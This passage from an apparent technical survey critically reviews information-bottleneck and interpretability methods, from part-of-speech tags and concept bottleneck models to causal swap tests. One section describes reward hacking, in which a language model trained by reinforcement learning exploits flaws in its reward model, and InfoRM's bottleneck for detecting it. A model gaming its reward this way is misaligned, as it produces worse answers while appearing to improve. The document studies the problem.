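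At β = 0.001, the discrete tags kept 71 per cent of the information in the standard part-of-speech labels, averaged over the nine languages. This percentage is I(A;Z)/H(A), where A is the part of speech and Z is the tag. It doesn't measure how much of the information in Z is about part of speech. In English, the tags for one ELMo layer kept 76 per cent of 2.49 nats, or about 1.9 nats, but 64 tags can hold up to 4.16 nats. Li and Eisner found that the tags also reflected tense, number and transitivity. A classifier given only a verb's tag distinguished transitive from intransitive English verbs with 87 per cent accuracy.

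A continuous Z could also score well simply by storing the word, because in English a word's identity alone provides 91 per cent of the information about its part of speech. Li and Eisner tested for this by training a classifier to predict the word's stem, such as "play" for "player", from Z. With light compression, the classifier's error rate could be below 15 per cent. With stronger compression, at β = 0.01, it rose to 89 per cent for one ELMo layer and 66 per cent for the other. The stronger compression therefore removed much of the information about individual words, though the classifier still recovered about a third of the stems in the second case. Some of those may belong to function words such as "of", whose identity matters for parsing.

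They also asked whether a word's code describes that word or its neighbours, since an ELMo vector contains information about both. To control this, they penalized information in the code that came from the sentence beyond what the word itself provides. Even without the penalty, that information made up only about 3.5 of the 50 nats in a code, so most of each code was about its own word.

In a plot of the continuous codes, most parts of speech formed separate clusters, but common and proper nouns overlapped, although the human categories separate them. Li and Eisner explain that both can serve as arguments of verbs and prepositions and can take determiners and adjectives, so parsing did not require distinguishing them. As β fell during training, the discrete tags first separated nouns, adjectives, adverbs and verbs, and later split off smaller groups such as possessive pronouns and question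 words.

A parser using the learned tags was more accurate than one using the human labels in six of the nine languages. In English, it attached 74.2 per cent of words correctly, compared with 71.2 per cent for the human labels. Li and Eisner describe the two sets of tags as equally fine-grained, but they matched them on how random a word's tag is given its vector, not on I(X;Z), so the learned tags may have done better partly because they held more information. The continuous codes did better still, at 85.1 per cent in English, compared with 82.4 per cent for the uncompressed vectors.

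### How the choice of space can decide the comparison

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared language models with people more broadly. They digitised three psychology studies from the 1970s, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, and include ratings of how typical each item is of its category. For each of more than 40 models, they grouped the embeddings of these items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They measured the clusters' agreement with the human categories by adjusted mutual information, which is 0 on average for random groupings and 1 for identical ones.

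Agreement averaged about 0.45 for the models' input embeddings and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the best layer was chosen by its agreement with people. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times larger. Agreement within categories was much weaker. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, for example, but these ratings correlated only weakly with how close each item's embedding was to that of its category name. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that process text from left to right.

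These results show that the models' embeddings contain something like the human categories. Shani and colleagues also conclude that the models compress more efficiently than people do, and the evidence for this is weak. They had no external target, so they replaced the prediction term with the spread of the embeddings within each cluster:

I(X;C) + β · (average squared distance of an item from the centre of its cluster),

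where C is the cluster and β here multiplies the distance. Clusters from the models scored better than human categories in every comparison. But the clustering algorithm, k-means, searches for groups that minimise this very distance, in the same embedding space. Human categories could hardly have won.

If four items have word embeddings at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, k-means groups the first two and the last two, and the average squared distance from an item to its group's mean is 0.25. If people group 0 with 10 and 1 with 11, the average is 25. Both groupings carry 1 bit of information about the items, so they differ only on the second term, where the human grouping looks a hundred times worse. It would look better in a space that reflected whatever features people used to group the items. A fairer test would score both groupings on how well they predict an external target, such as which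 properties the items have.

### Training the variable to match named concepts

A concept bottleneck model builds human concepts into the variable from the start. It first predicts a list of named properties, such as the wing colour and bill shape of a bird in a photograph, and then predicts the class from that list alone. Training requires images labelled with both the concepts and the class. Each coordinate of Z is the score for one named concept, which fixes the axes. A person can also correct a wrong concept and see whether the prediction improves.

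However, a concept's name may not describe all the information in its score. Suppose two species both have red wings. A model could give the "red wings" concept a score of 0.90 for one species and 0.99 for the other. The concept prediction is correct for both, so concept accuracy is perfect, but the classifier can use the difference to tell the species apart. The score then carries information about the species that has nothing to do with wing colour, which researchers call leakage. If a user confirms that the wings are red by setting the score to 1, the classifier loses that information and its prediction may get worse.

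Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, tried to reduce leakage by penalising the information that the concept scores carry about the image. Write Z for the concept scores and U for the hidden layer from which the model computes them. Their stated objective is to maximise

I(U;Z) + I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z).

Taken literally, this doesn't do what they want. If the model computes U from the image without noise, then I(U;Z) = I(X;Z), and the objective becomes I(Z;Y) + (1 − β) I(X;Z), which rewards information about the image whenever β is below 1. The trainable loss avoids the problem by replacing I(U;Z) with a term for predicting the human concept labels, C:

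E[ −log q(y|z) ] + E[ −log q(c|u) ] + β I(X;Z).

The model adds Gaussian noise to the concept scores and estimates I(X;Z) from samples. A second version does not estimate I(X;Z) separately. It rewards the entropy of the concept scores with weight 1 − β, so β no longer acts directly as a weight on compression.

### Results with the concept bottleneck

Galliamov and colleagues added their penalty to what they count as six families of concept bottleneck models. Four variants differ in whether the class predictor receives yes-or-no concepts (hard) or graded scores (soft), and in whether the two stages train jointly or independently. ProbCBM predicts a distribution for each concept, IntCEM is trained to benefit from corrections to its concepts, and AR-CBM predicts the concepts in sequence. The benchmarks were CUB, with 200 bird species and 112 concepts, AwA2, with 50 animals and 45 concepts, and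 aPY, with 32 varied classes. The table gives class accuracy in per cent, first without the penalty and then with the version that estimates I(X;Z).

| Model | CUB | AwA2 | aPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, joint | 65.0 → 65.5 | 85.3 → 85.6 | – |
| Hard, independent | 64.4 → 69.1 | 83.6 → 83.4 | – |
| Soft, joint | 70.8 → 72.6 | 87.6 → 87.4 | 79.7 → 86.0 |
| Soft, independent | 63.9 → 64.6 | 85.2 → 85.3 | 79.2 → 84.8 |
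| ProbCBM | 71.8 → 73.4 | 88.0 → 88.3 | 86.3 → 86.8 |
| IntCEM | 75.9 → 77.3 | 88.4 → 88.6 | 86.9 → 87.7 |
| AR-CBM | 76.1 → 77.4 | 88.4 → 87.9 | 87.3 → 87.9 |
| Ordinary classifier without concepts | 91.9 | 89.3 | 86.6 |

The penalty usually raised class accuracy on CUB and aPY. On AwA2 it made little difference, and the second version lowered class accuracy for four of the seven models, so the paper's claim of "uniformly higher class accuracy" is too strong. Concept accuracy hardly changed on CUB, staying between 95 and 96.2 per cent. On the other benchmarks, it fell by up to about a percentage point in some models.

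Differences of half a point also deserve little weight. The appendix reports an accuracy of 64.7 per cent for the hard, joint model on CUB with the penalty, which is below the baseline. The baselines are earlier published figures, although Galliamov and colleagues say their reruns agreed with them to within a standard deviation. Without the penalty, training the soft, joint model for 1,000 epochs instead of 100 raised its accuracy from 70.8 to 79.5 per cent. Adding the penalty raised it by another 1.5 points.

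They measured leakage in two ways. The oracle impurity score compares how well each concept's score predicts the other concepts with how well its true label predicts them. If red wings and short bills often occur together, a perfect "red wings" score will predict short bills to some extent, and only predictive power beyond that counts as leakage. The niche impurity score measures how well the scores of unrelated concepts predict a concept, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect prediction. For the soft, joint model on CUB, the niche score fell from 66.3 to 62.3, and the oracle score, which is 0 when there is no leakage, fell from 4.7 to 2.0. For the hard, independent model, both changes were well within the spread between runs.

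When Galliamov and colleagues removed the half of the concepts most informative about the class, the oracle score of the soft, joint model rose to 16.3 without the penalty and 13.2 with it. An incomplete list of concepts therefore increases leakage far more than the penalty reduces it. Both measures also detect only information about other named concepts, so they could miss a signal about anything not on the list. The leakage results for AwA2 are less trustworthy, because the figures for the unregularised ProbCBM and AR-CBM are identical to those for CUB, which looks like a copying error.

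The evidence from interventions is stronger. At test time, Galliamov and colleagues replaced groups of predicted concepts with the true labels, in random order, and averaged class accuracy across every number of corrected groups. For the soft, joint model, the penalty raised this average from 54.4 to 64.6 per cent on CUB and from 84.8 to 92.2 on AwA2. With the penalty, accuracy rose steadily as they corrected more groups, whereas without it accuracy dipped partway through. We would expect this dip if corrections removed hidden signals that the classifier relied on. When they replaced 64 of CUB's concepts with random ones, the average was slightly lower with the penalty than without it (29.3 against 32.1). They consider this sensitivity useful for detecting a bad list of concepts.

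It is less clear that compression caused the improvement. The penalty is meant to lower I(X;Z), and it did in IntCEM, but in the soft, joint model I(X;Z) was higher with the penalty than without it. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model compresses too much and discards useful features. They also tried six values of the compression weight β between 0.1 and 0.9 on the soft, joint model, and its class accuracy on CUB stayed between 72.2 and 72.9 per cent. Since a ninefold increase in β had so little effect, compression may not explain the improvement. The noise in the concept scores is another possible cause, which they could test by training the same noisy model with β set to zero.

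A variable's name can also be accurate on some inputs but not others. The forum post *Do reward models encode what their labels claim* examines ArmoRM, which has 19 outputs with names such as helpfulness, honesty and safety. On two structured evaluation datasets, 17 or 18 of the 19 outputs predicted human judgements better than chance, but only one did on a set of more natural conversations.

### Unusual codes in a reward model

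ArmoRM is a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers by how much people would like them. Developers use these scores to train the language model by reinforcement learning. If the training goes too far, the language model learns to exploit flaws in the reward model, and its answers score higher but get worse. This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, put a bottleneck in the reward model to remove features that people don't care about, such as the length of an answer. X is a prompt with an answer, and Y is which of two answers people preferred. The encoder is a language model that outputs a Gaussian code, and a small network g turns the code into a score. If people preferred answer 1 to answer 2, the loss is

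ln[ 1 + exp( g(z₂) − g(z₁) ) ] + β [ D( p(z|x₁) ‖ r(z) ) + D( p(z|x₂) ‖ r(z) ) ],

which is the VIB loss for a choice between two answers, with a standard normal reference r(z).

The first test of InfoRM used a larger reward model in place of human judges, so that the true quality of the answers could be measured. With an ordinary reward model, the true score eventually fell while the model's own score kept rising. With InfoRM, both kept rising, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In a test on real preference data with 7-billion-parameter models, GPT-4 compared answers to prompts about helpfulness. It rated the answers from the model trained with InfoRM better in 54.5 per cent of cases, and those from the model trained with an ordinary reward model better in 12 per cent. When the ordinary reward model was combined with the usual penalty for drifting from the original language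 model, the figures were 49 and 19.5 per cent.

The bottleneck also gave them a way to detect over-optimisation. They compared the codes of answers from before and after reinforcement learning, and asked GPT-4 to identify over-optimised answers by signs such as excessive caution, repetition or ignoring the request. Most of the answers GPT-4 identified had codes far from those of the answers from before reinforcement learning. The pattern was weak in reward models without a bottleneck.

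Miao and colleagues measure how far the new answers' codes lie from those of the original answers. They group the new codes into clusters, multiply the number of answers in each cluster by the distance from its centre to the nearest original answer, and add up the results. If 1,000 new answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the total is 500. If 50 of them instead form a separate cluster at a distance of 20, the total is 950 × 0.5 + 50 × 20 = 1,475. In a run with an ordinary reward model, the total jumped between training steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Such a jump could serve as a signal to stop training.

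This method doesn't need meaningful coordinates, because rotating Z leaves all distances unchanged. For the same reason, it doesn't show what is wrong with an unusual answer. Reinforcement learning is supposed to change the answers, so a large distance could reflect a new kind of good answer. The evidence that it usually reflects a bad one comes from GPT-4's judgements, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that when GPT-4 compares answers, its verdicts depend on the wording of the prompt.

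### Looking inside the bottleneck with sparse autoencoders

Researchers can apply a second interpretability method to the learned code Z to find out what it contains. Sparse autoencoders are a natural choice because sparsity is one of the extra assumptions that can pick out particular axes, and rotating Z only rotates the directions the autoencoder finds.

The directions still need names. *SAFER* (2025) describes a typical procedure for naming them in an ordinary reward model. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one layer and selects the features that differ most between preferred and rejected answers in a safety dataset. GPT-4o then rates how relevant each one is to safety, and features with the highest rating, 5, get the label "safety-related". This label is another model's description of the feature, so it is a hypothesis that needs testing.

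Liu and Shukla, in *Compression at a Cost*, used sparse autoencoders to examine what a bottleneck removes. They trained reward models on safety-oriented preference data with different values of β, then trained autoencoders on the activations immediately before and after the bottleneck. They report that the spurious features disappeared entirely after the bottleneck, but that the safety features also became weaker. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, ordinary models had a higher average score than the bottleneck model with the best β. Liu and Shukla conclude that the bottleneck produces specialised safety auditors but reduces general ability.

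Only the abstract of this work is public on the ICML site, and it doesn't give the size of the models, the loss in benchmark score or the rule for calling a feature spurious. The missing rule matters most, since a feature can vanish from the second autoencoder either because the information is gone or because Z holds it in a form that the autoencoder doesn't represent as a separate direction. Training a classifier to predict a spurious property, such as answer length, from Z would help distinguish these cases, much as Li and Eisner did with word stems.

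The lower benchmark average is compatible with the gains that Miao and colleagues found, because they judged a language model's answers after reinforcement learning, whereas RewardBench tests the reward model's own choices. The lower average is also partly to be expected from the objective. When Y is a preference about safety, information about whether a mathematical proof is correct may do little to predict it, in which case a bottleneck should discard that information. It is harder to explain why the safety features weakened, since they should help predict Y. Either they contributed less than their labels suggest, or the compression was strong enough to remove useful information too.

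## Testing whether the network uses what the variable keeps

An encoder learns from correlations between activations and a target, so it can keep information that accompanies the target but that the network doesn't use to produce its output. Li and colleagues class the bottleneck's penalty as a generic constraint rather than a causal one. Some causal constraints rely on observations with and without an intervention. To find out what a network uses, a researcher has to change its activations and see what happens to the output.

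### Properties that a network holds without needing them

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks hold information that doesn't help with their task. The task was to classify whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In one control, they trained networks only on the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the classification. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They then froze the networks and trained a probe to predict the tense of other sentences from the networks' sentence vectors. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent for one of the four architectures, where chance is 50.

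| Property | Varied during training | Constant during training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Across all four architectures, holding the property constant never lowered accuracy by more than 2.7 points. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, which already differ between "walk" and "walked". When the architecture above was trained on all the data, starting with random vectors instead reduced the accuracy for tense from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. But even with random vectors, holding tense constant lowered accuracy only from 63.8 to 63.1 per cent.

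The control is imperfect because Ravichander and colleagues selected the pairs with an automatic parser. This procedure matched the benchmark's own tense labels only 89 per cent of the time, so the pairs probably included some other tenses. A synthetic experiment avoids this problem. Networks had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and the researchers inserted a *c* at a random later position in half of the strings. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance. In networks with fewer hidden units, the probe's accuracy fell while accuracy on the main task stayed the same.

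A bottleneck trained to predict the network's output should also discard the *c*, because the *c* does not help predict that output. But compression can't remove information that predicts the output but that the network doesn't use. In another version of the experiment, Ravichander and colleagues inserted a *c* into both strings whenever they began with the same letter. An encoder trained on such data could keep either the comparison of first letters or the presence of *c*, and its loss would not show which one the network used.

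### Controls that leave the network alone

The easiest tests to run check whether the encoder itself could be responsible for the result. They can't show that the network uses the information the variable keeps, but a variable that fails them isn't worth testing further.

One control is to train the encoder and decoder on shuffled targets, as described earlier for measuring information. *Pareto Probing* (2020) credits Hewitt and Liang with a related score for probes, selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a control version of it. Selectivity was −2.6 points for the ELMo word embeddings that Voita and Titov tested, so the probe's high accuracy on parts of speech was not evidence about the embeddings.

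Another control is to train the same encoder on an untrained copy of the network, keeping the trained network's outputs as the target. Untrained activations can still identify the input, so only the difference between the results for the trained and untrained networks can be due to training.

A third check is to repeat the training with new seeds. The axes of Z can differ between runs, so it is better to compare which inputs the encoders map to similar codes, or how well one run's code predicts another's, than to compare single coordinates.

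The last control is a baseline of the same size, such as the same number of principal components, with a similar amount of noise. If the principal components predict Y equally well, the encoder has found nothing that depends on the choice of target.

### Putting the variable back into the network

A replacement test checks whether the rest of the network can work from Z alone. It requires a function g that turns a code back into an activation vector. VIB does not provide one, because its decoder predicts Y. For discrete codes, g(z) can be the average activation vector over all inputs with code z. For continuous codes, g can be fitted by regressing the activations on Z.

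The researcher runs the network on an input, replaces the layer's activations with g(z), and lets the later layers finish. Let D_Z be the average KL divergence between the original output distribution and the new one. Replacing the activations with their overall mean, which has no information about the input, gives a second divergence, D_mean. The score is

1 − D_Z / D_mean.

The score is 1 if the replacement leaves the output unchanged and 0 if it is no better than the mean. For example, if D_mean is 2 nats and D_Z is 0.3 nats, the score is 0.85. Comparing with the mean is important because many outputs are easy to predict. A language model might produce the right next word half the time even with the layer's information removed.

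Z can get a low score even if the network uses it, because the replacement test measures whether Z holds everything the later layers need from that layer. Consider a network that adds two digits and always writes a two-digit answer, such as 12 for 7 + 5 or 05 for 2 + 3. The encoder is meant to keep the carry in Z, which is 1 when the sum is at least 10. The carry alone is not enough to write the answer. If all 100 pairs of digits are equally common, the sum has 4.03 bits of entropy, and 3.04 bits remain once the carry is known. Even if the later layers turned each replacement into the best possible forecast, the score would be only 1 − 3.04/4.03 = 0.25.

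A high score can also mislead. Suppose the encoder reads a very early layer, before the network has added anything. A large encoder could do the addition itself, and a flexible g could learn activations that make the later layers output the encoder's answer. The score would be perfect even though the early layer never computed the sum. Using averages for g makes this less likely, because g then receives no training signal from the output.

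### Swapping the variable between two inputs

A swap tests a more specific claim by replacing the value of Z on one input with its value on another, leaving the rest of the activations alone, and checking whether the output changes as the claim predicts.

Let B be the input whose activations we change and A the input that supplies the new value. One way to make the swap is

new activations = h_B + g(z_A) − g(z_B),

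where h_B is the original activation vector. The subtraction removes the typical effect of B's code and the addition puts in that of A's. Everything about B that g doesn't represent stays in place. Running the encoder on the new activations should return z_A, which is a quick check that the edit worked.

In the addition network, the units digit is the last digit of a + b and the tens digit is the carry. If Z holds the carry and the later layers use it, a swap should change the tens digit but not the units digit. The table compares this prediction with two alternatives.

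| Input B | Input A | Output if Z holds the carry | Output if Z holds the whole sum | Output if the network ignores Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 7 + 5 | 15 | 12 | 05 |
| 7 + 5 | 2 + 3 | 02 | 05 | 12 |
| 7 + 5 | 8 + 6 | 12 | 14 | 12 |

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted output. It needs a baseline because a variable with no effect would still score 50.5 per cent. Of the 100 pairs of digits, 45 produce a carry, so two random inputs have the same carry with probability 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505, and swaps between such inputs are predicted to change nothing. It is better to report swaps between different carries and swaps between equal carries separately. The equal-carry swaps test whether Z holds anything more than the carry.

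With single digits, the carry is also the first digit of the answer, so Z might hold part of the finished answer instead of an intermediate step. Two-digit sums can distinguish these possibilities. For example, 27 + 15 = 42 has a carry from the units column, while 42 + 31 = 73 has none. Replacing Z in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer to 32 if Z holds the carry, or to 72 if Z holds the tens digit of the answer.

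If a swap has no effect, the network may still use the carry. The network could store another copy elsewhere, or read the carry from other activations in the same layer.

Inputs with a carry also have larger digits on average, so if g is computed by averaging, g(1) − g(0) includes some of the difference in digit size, and the swap may disturb the units digit. The researcher can reduce this problem by averaging over sets of inputs in which the other variables are balanced.

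Some compressed variables don't have a definite effect to test. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) gives the example of total cholesterol, the sum of one kind that lowers the rate of heart disease and another that raises it. The effect of raising the total depends on which kind increases. Setting Z is ambiguous in the same way if the encoder merges activations that predict the same output but respond differently to later changes. One sign of this is that swaps give widely different results for different choices of input A, even though those inputs supply the same code.

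### Swaps that act through an inactive pathway

A swap can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units are

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x,

and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The network passes x through h₃. Nothing reads h₁, and h₂ is inactive, because it is always zero, though it would affect the output if it weren't.

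We now take the value along a single direction, the one that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, from an input of 5 and swap it into an input of 1. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We would expect the same output from replacing x, but h₃ still holds the old value. The value along this direction differs between the two inputs because of h₁ and affects the output because of h₂. These two facts are unrelated, but the swap uses the difference in h₁ to change h₂, which then changes the output.

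Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, where the relevant variable was which of the two names came first. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction by gradient descent so that swapping it has the desired effect on the output. They applied it to the feedforward part of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and to the running sum to which all layers add their results. The first column of numbers is the average fall in the correct name's lead over the wrong name in the model's output. A fall of more than 100 per cent means that the wrong name now leads. The second column is the share of predictions that flipped.

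| What they swapped | Fall in preference, per cent | Predictions flipped, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the feedforward layer | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without the part its output weights ignore | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| The whole feedforward layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| One direction in the running sum | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without the part that the relevant attention heads ignore | 127.5 | 63.1 |
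| The whole running sum | 123.6 | 54.8 |

Swapping one direction in the feedforward layer had a large effect, but swapping the whole layer, which contains that direction, did not shift the output in the expected way. The layer has 3,072 activations and its output weights produce only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on the rest of the network. Many directions like h₁ can therefore exist. Overfitting doesn't explain the result, since the test sentences used different names and templates. The running sum passed the same checks. Every earlier contribution at that token position goes through it, so no earlier component can bypass the swap.

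Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" because they regard such directions as real facts about how information is distributed across a network. They also argue that flipping 4.2 per cent of predictions amounts to finding nothing, since their own swaps in another model succeeded about 85 per cent of the time. Makelov and colleagues had defended the weaker measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so three components with an effect this large would together change the prediction.

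Wu and colleagues' main technical point is that the check, which removes the ignored part of a direction, would reject h₃, the one unit in the three-unit network that really carries x. Swapping h₃ from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives an output of 5, as it should, but they calculate that the output is only 1.8 without the ignored part of that direction. However, their calculation also shortens the direction. If we restore its length, as Makelov and colleagues' description of swapping the subspace requires, the output is 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 under the check, so the check can't tell the two apart in this network. The comparison with the whole layer doesn't depend on that check, and it is the better evidence in GPT-2.

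For a learned encoder, the danger depends on how g is trained. In the three-unit network, h₁ and h₃ are always equal, so an encoder trained to predict x may read either. If g is an average or a regression, g(z) is (x, 0, x) either way. A swap then changes h₁ and h₃ together and leaves h₂ at zero, so the output becomes 5 through the normal route. If gradient descent instead trains g to make swaps succeed, g can learn to write to h₂. It is therefore safer to train the encoder on prediction and g on reconstruction, and to use swaps only for testing.

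*Parasite Features* (2026) finds that even linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into something that imitates a hypothesised variable. More expressive maps make such results more likely. For example, a subject's gender can appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), there is no limit to how severe that last problem can be. The paper studies swaps made through an invertible map φ, which turns the activations into an equal number of new coordinates. Some of these coordinates stand for a variable in a proposed algorithm, such as the carry. The researcher replaces them with their values from another input, applies the inverse of φ, and runs the rest of the network. φ is usually linear, but the theory behind the method doesn't require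 it to be.

Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, a perfect φ exists for any algorithm that solves the task and any network that meets these conditions:

- there are at most countably many inputs, as with text;
- different inputs always give different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some activations would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough units in the right order to match the steps of the algorithm;
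- the network solves the task.

The addition network shows why this is possible. After a swap, the coordinates combine the carry from 7 + 5 with everything else from 2 + 3. This combination never occurs in normal use, so the inverse of φ can send it to any unused activation vector, including one that makes the network write 15. A flexible enough φ can do this for every combination, in effect storing the right answers in a table. The second condition is realistic for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove it for transformers with random initial weights, and Nikolaou and colleagues later prove it for trained ones.

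Their experiments show that gradient descent can find such maps. On a task that compares two pairs of vectors, a nonlinear map scored over 80 per cent on a network with random weights. They then ran the indirect-object task on Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order of the names. The nonlinear map scored 100 per cent on randomly initialised models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every step, including the start. A linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

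A deep encoder with a deep g is also a flexible map, so a high swap score means little if the map was trained on those swaps. The maps failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training, which suggests that new kinds of input are a stronger test than new examples of the same kind. Sutter and colleagues also recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network represents the variable linearly. Without such a reason, they see no principled way to balance accuracy against complexity, which was also a problem for probes.

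It is uncertain how much a restriction to linear maps would miss. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do. This is some support for linear maps, but researchers have mostly searched with linear methods, which would tend to miss nonlinear variables.

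*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) also suggests assigning each variable a separate part of the network, penalising maps that assume away a causal influence, and changing several variables at once to test how they interact, though it describes these safeguards as partial remedies. For a learned encoder, it is at least as useful to run the whole procedure on an untrained network. If the method finds the carry in random weights, it isn't measuring anything the network learned.

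### Sequences whose best summary is known

All these tests are easier to judge when we know what Z should be, as we do when a known process with hidden states generates the sequence. The minimal sufficient statistic of the past is then the belief about the current hidden state, which is the probability of each state given everything observed so far. This assumes that different beliefs imply different forecasts of the future.

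Suppose a machine is either sound or faulty, and stays in its current condition from one step to the next with probability 0.9. At each step it prints a 1 with probability 0.8 if it is sound and 0.2 if it is faulty, and otherwise prints a 0. Let p be the probability that it is sound, starting at 0.5. After a 1, Bayes' rule gives 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and allowing for a possible change of condition gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. p then rises to 0.84 if the next symbol is a 1 and falls to 0.43 if it is a 0. However long the sequence, p contains all the information in the past symbols that helps predict future ones.

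With three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can occur may form an intricate pattern. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by processes with hidden states. They found a linear map from the activations to the beliefs that reproduced the predicted pattern, even when the pattern was a fractal. For some processes the pattern was in the final layer, and for others it was spread over several layers.

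This is a more demanding result than decoding a single label, because the theory specifies the position of every point in advance. The restriction to linear maps matters because a flexible map could compute the belief from any activations that identify the sequence. But a linear fit is still evidence only that the activations contain the belief, not that the network uses it. The machine example suggests a swap that would test use. A belief of 0.74 implies a probability of 0.64 that the next symbol is a 1, and a belief of 0.43 implies 0.46. If the network uses the belief, replacing the first value with the second should move its forecast from 0.64 to 0.46, and should also change its forecasts for later symbols by amounts we can calculate.

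Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a learned bottleneck with the true states of continuous systems. They simulated six systems with three variables each, such as the Lorenz attractor, a standard model of chaotic motion, and used three systems for training and the other three for testing. They randomly rotated each system's states into ten dimensions, with added noise, and fed the result to a reservoir, a recurrent network of 500 units with fixed random weights. A linear bottleneck compressed the reservoir's state, and a linear readout predicted the next step from the bottleneck. They trained only the bottleneck and the readout, and limited the bottleneck only by its width, with no penalty on information.

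The network without the bottleneck fitted the training data but failed on new rotations and new systems. Once the bottleneck was added, predictions on both improved as it widened and were best at ten dimensions, the width of the input. Rajpal and Goodman then reduced the bottleneck to its first three principal components and compared them with the true states using canonical correlation analysis, which ignores the choice of axes. The match was also closest at ten dimensions.

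The network must use the bottleneck in this design, because the readout receives nothing else. It is less clear whether training discovered the true states. The input is a rotated copy of those states with some noise, so its first three principal components should already match them well if the noise is small. Rajpal and Goodman do not report this baseline. A bottleneck of ten numbers could also hold a combination of the current input and its recent direction of change, which would help predict any smooth system under any rotation. That might explain why ten dimensions worked best even though the systems have only three.

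They also report that a bottleneck loss, computed from the three components, rose early in training and then fell. One term of that loss is the information the components contain about the reservoir's state. This term is infinite under the paper's Gaussian formula because the components have no added noise. The reported finite values must come from how the software handles the calculation, so they are weak evidence about compression.
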